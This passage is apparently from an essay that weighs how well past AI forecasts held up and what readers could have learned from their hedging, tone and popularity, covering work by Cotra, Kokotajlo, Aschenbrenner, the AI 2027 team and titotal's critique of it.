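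In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 and the chances of many earlier events. When the institute later checked the early questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of the long-run risk. Among these participants, a good short-term record is therefore not a reason to prefer a forecaster's view of whether AI will kill everyone.

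All these scores also depend heavily on how fast AI happened to improve over a few years. Someone who expects fast progress will do well on dozens of questions if progress is fast, and badly on all of them if it is slow, so their record may contain little more information than one or two independent tests would.

People can disagree about how to score a prediction even when it gives a number and a date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* called this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. A commenter objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially as it was not yet April. The scorer agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording.

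### What readers could have learned from tone and votes

Forecasters who hedged were not reliably more accurate. Cotra and Kokotajlo both warned readers not to take their numbers or stories too literally, but Kokotajlo's story held up better than Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Superforecasters state their doubts as exact probabilities, and in Todd's scoring they did worse than company leaders, who have strong incentives to sound sure. Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since several of the confident predictions in Taylor's list failed within months. Cotra's doubts were informative in one respect, because the input she was least sure of in 2020 was the one that failed.

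A forecast's hedges are also easily lost, because readers often get the forecast secondhand from someone who found the main number easier to repeat than the warnings. Far more people saw the year in AI 2027's title than saw its probabilities, and Cotra was sensible to worry, for the same reason, about people sharing charts without the accompanying text.

Readers disagree about which format deserves trust. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* complained that Cotra's 169 pages of equations and graphs still seem more impressive than the fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacked them. The commenter argued that any bureaucracy can get someone to write such a report, which will tend to reach a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy, and that work should be judged only by its valid steps and final accuracy, not by its length or format. That is good advice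 for judging Cotra's report today, but nobody could check its final accuracy in 2020.

titotal suspects that AI 2027 spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. An EA Forum user called Manuel recommended it as the best-researched report they knew of on a plausible AI catastrophe, and suggested sharing it with newcomers and sceptics. The appendices probably reassured many people who never opened the code. The story put off other readers. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of it had felt like science fiction to her, and that many people had asked why they should trust it. Anyone who rejected forecasts in 2021 because they felt like science fiction would have dismissed *What 2026 looks like*, one of the better forecasts of its time.

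In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the critic, titotal, for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. Titotal was much more careful in the post itself, disclaiming expertise in AI and telling readers to assume that blog posts, including that one, contain errors. The blunt title may have brought more readers to a technical argument that was mostly sound about the bugs. It may also have convinced people who read nothing else that the whole scenario was worthless, which does not follow from bugs in one appendix.

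Votes are even harder to assess from these cases, because the four works had different goals and no similar set of obscure forecasts exists for comparison. Even if three of the four were judged right and they were a random sample from a much larger group of popular forecasts, the share of that group that is right could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The correlation between karma and review votes does not help, because Cotra's report did very well in the review despite its mistaken input.

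Popularity did bring scrutiny. titotal was content to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but wrote a critique because the scenario kept spreading. The critique came out less than three months after the scenario, and the team corrected its model. The same mistakes in an obscure post might never have been corrected. A famous work's initial score does not reflect this advantage, though a good objection can take more than five years to appear, as it did for the weak comparisons in Cotra's report.

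### Right forecasts, right reasons and right advice

A forecast can come true for a reason its author did not foresee. Kokotajlo predicted useful AI assistants by 2026, but he thought developers would build them by training language models to play games, starting with Diplomacy. Developers instead trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. A reader who had trusted his explanation might have watched the wrong companies and experiments.

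The blogger nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's report, warning that a complicated model could depend on one or two uncertain inputs. His main example was the growth of computing power. Alexander thinks he was wrong about computing power but right about the general danger, because algorithmic progress turned out to be such an input. Judging nostalgebraist only by his conclusions would have underrated his analysis.

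Correcting a forecast does not always change the decisions people base on it. The AI 2027 team gives the example of whether to go to law school, which takes years to pay off. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI before they graduate might still sensibly go. Lowering the team's chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30% was a large correction, but many people would make the same plans at either figure. titotal objected to anyone basing life decisions on such a weak model. The team answered that people have to make these decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. A flawed model only improves on judgment alone if people discount it for its flaws, and those who had not read titotal's critique did not know how much to discount this one.

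*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* suggests that Cotra's report probably made the policies of effective altruists worse. This could be true if funders who expected AI in the 2050s put off urgent work. But Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, which might have justified great urgency. Measuring the harm would require knowing what the funders would have supported without the report, and whether those projects would have helped.

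None of these scorings tests advice that way. The AI 2027 team could check whether companies had released agents and how much revenue they earned, but as one commenter noted, nobody can similarly grade the claim that a model is "aligned". The team also found that the leading company had almost no lead. This probably matters more for the testing law than the exact date a superhuman coder arrives, because a company that gives up six months might fall behind several rivals.
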